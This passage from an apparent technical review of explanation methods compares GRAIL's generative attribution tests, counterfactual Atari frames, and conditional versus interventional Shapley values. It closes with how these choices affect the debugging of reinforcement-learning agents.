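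Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether each method's scores ranked the parts of a signal in the same order as the effects of removing them. They ran the test once with generated replacements for the removed parts and once with conventional, unrealistic ones. The table gives the rank correlations (1 is perfect agreement) for four of the six datasets. "Best rival" is the highest score among 12 other methods.

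| Data | GRAIL, generated | Best rival, generated | GRAIL, conventional | Best rival, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heart recordings (LUDB) | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Industrial sensor (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |

GRAIL clearly beat its rivals when the test used generated replacements, but lost when it used conventional ones. The generated test favours GRAIL because GRAIL calculates its scores with the same kind of replacement. Menadjiev and colleagues report both tests for this reason, but they state that GRAIL wins on real data even with conventional replacements. Their results don't support this, since eight of the 12 rivals beat it on the ECG data.

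The generated signals may be less realistic than the method requires. Menadjiev and colleagues compared the generator's predictions with real signals and found that its uncertainty was badly calibrated on the datasets where GRAIL scored best. By default, GRAIL also replaces a missing wave independently of the remaining waves, so each wave may look normal while the combination is one that no heart produces.

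The full calculation takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it is about a thousand times faster, but it scored 0.556 on the ECG data with generated replacements, compared with 0.872 for the full calculation.

### Generated Atari frames

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) applied generative models to Atari agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their method generates a second frame, as similar as possible to the original, in which the agent should choose a different action. A viewer then compares the two frames instead of reading a score for each pixel.

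They ran two studies with people who were not experts in machine learning. In the first, participants judged whether frames came from the real game or from the generator. In the second, participants tried to identify a flawed agent. Some saw generated frames, and others saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently. Participants identified the flawed agent more effectively with generated frames than with real frames or no explanation.

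This is evidence that the frames are useful, but it doesn't show that every visible difference affects the agent's choice of action. The generator may move an alien only because aliens tend to be elsewhere when agents take the other action. An experimenter could check this by undoing one difference at a time and running the agent on each resulting frame.

### Credit for a feature the network ignores

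Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two pixels are always equal in the data. Even with a perfect model of the data, projecting the gradient (1, 0) onto the data manifold gives (0.5, 0.5). The second pixel gets half the credit because it predicts the first, although f ignores it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the same effect with Shapley values. In its example, both pixels are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The output at (1, 1) is 0.5 above its average, and the table shows how the paper's calculation divides that 0.5 between the pixels for three functions that agree on all the data.

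| Function | Gradient | Projected gradient | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 11, −10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The projected gradients and the conditional values are the same in every row. This makes them hard to manipulate, but it also means they can't show which pixel a function reads, so they can't distinguish f from x₂. The interventional values do distinguish the functions, but for g they mostly reflect its response to inputs that never occur.

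Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should describe the function. The numbers fed into a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one number, we should set it ourselves and let the others vary as they normally do, which breaks any link between that number and the rest. This gives the interventional version and a score of 0 for the ignored pixel. SHAP, a widely used software package, was meant to compute conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was already the right quantity, and they warn against "improving" it.

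Others consider it useful to give credit to a feature the model ignores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the indirect influence debate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives an example from health records, in which a linear model predicted whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model did not receive their body mass index, but conditional Shapley values gave the index some credit because it is correlated with the other features. If the missing feature were a protected characteristic such as race, such credit could reveal that a model depends on it indirectly.

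The same paper argues that the right choice depends on the question, and it tests both versions in two settings. The first is a model that predicts loan defaults. Changing each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values lowered the predicted risk much more with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking sometimes placed features near the top that had little effect on the model. In the second setting, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the conditional ranking found more of them. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, so a ranking that accurately described the model missed some of the genes that determined the response.

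*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to avoid the choice by splitting the Shapley value into one part for the model's use of a feature and another for the feature's links to other features. The split still requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

### What this means for debugging an agent

Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with hint pixels that showed an expert's chosen action. The expert chose its action by looking at the game, so the positions of the ball and paddle help to predict which hint is lit. If an agent read only the hints, a conditional method would still credit the ball and paddle, making the agent look as if it were playing properly. An interventional method would credit only the hints, and a developer would need to know that the agent relied on them before removing them.

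An attribution that is true to the model therefore shows which pixels the network uses and what would make it fail, while one that is true to the data shows which situations in the game go with a given output. The second kind is useful for predicting how the agent will play while the game stays the same. If an agent retreats whenever an enemy is near, a developer may not care whether it detects the enemy itself or something that always appears with it.

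Like the attribution for g, an interventional map can consist mostly of responses to impossible frames, which could hide a fault that affects ordinary play. It is therefore not always the safer choice for finding faults. Comparing it with a conditional map would help, because a large difference between the two shows that correlated inputs or unrealistic combinations are affecting the result.

With a game, the developer can also change the state directly. In Breakout, the score and the missing bricks change together. Resetting the score to zero while leaving the wall as it is would show which of the two the agent relies on. The game would draw the resulting frame itself, but ordinary play never produces that frame. If two features always change together, no test confined to ordinary play can separate them.
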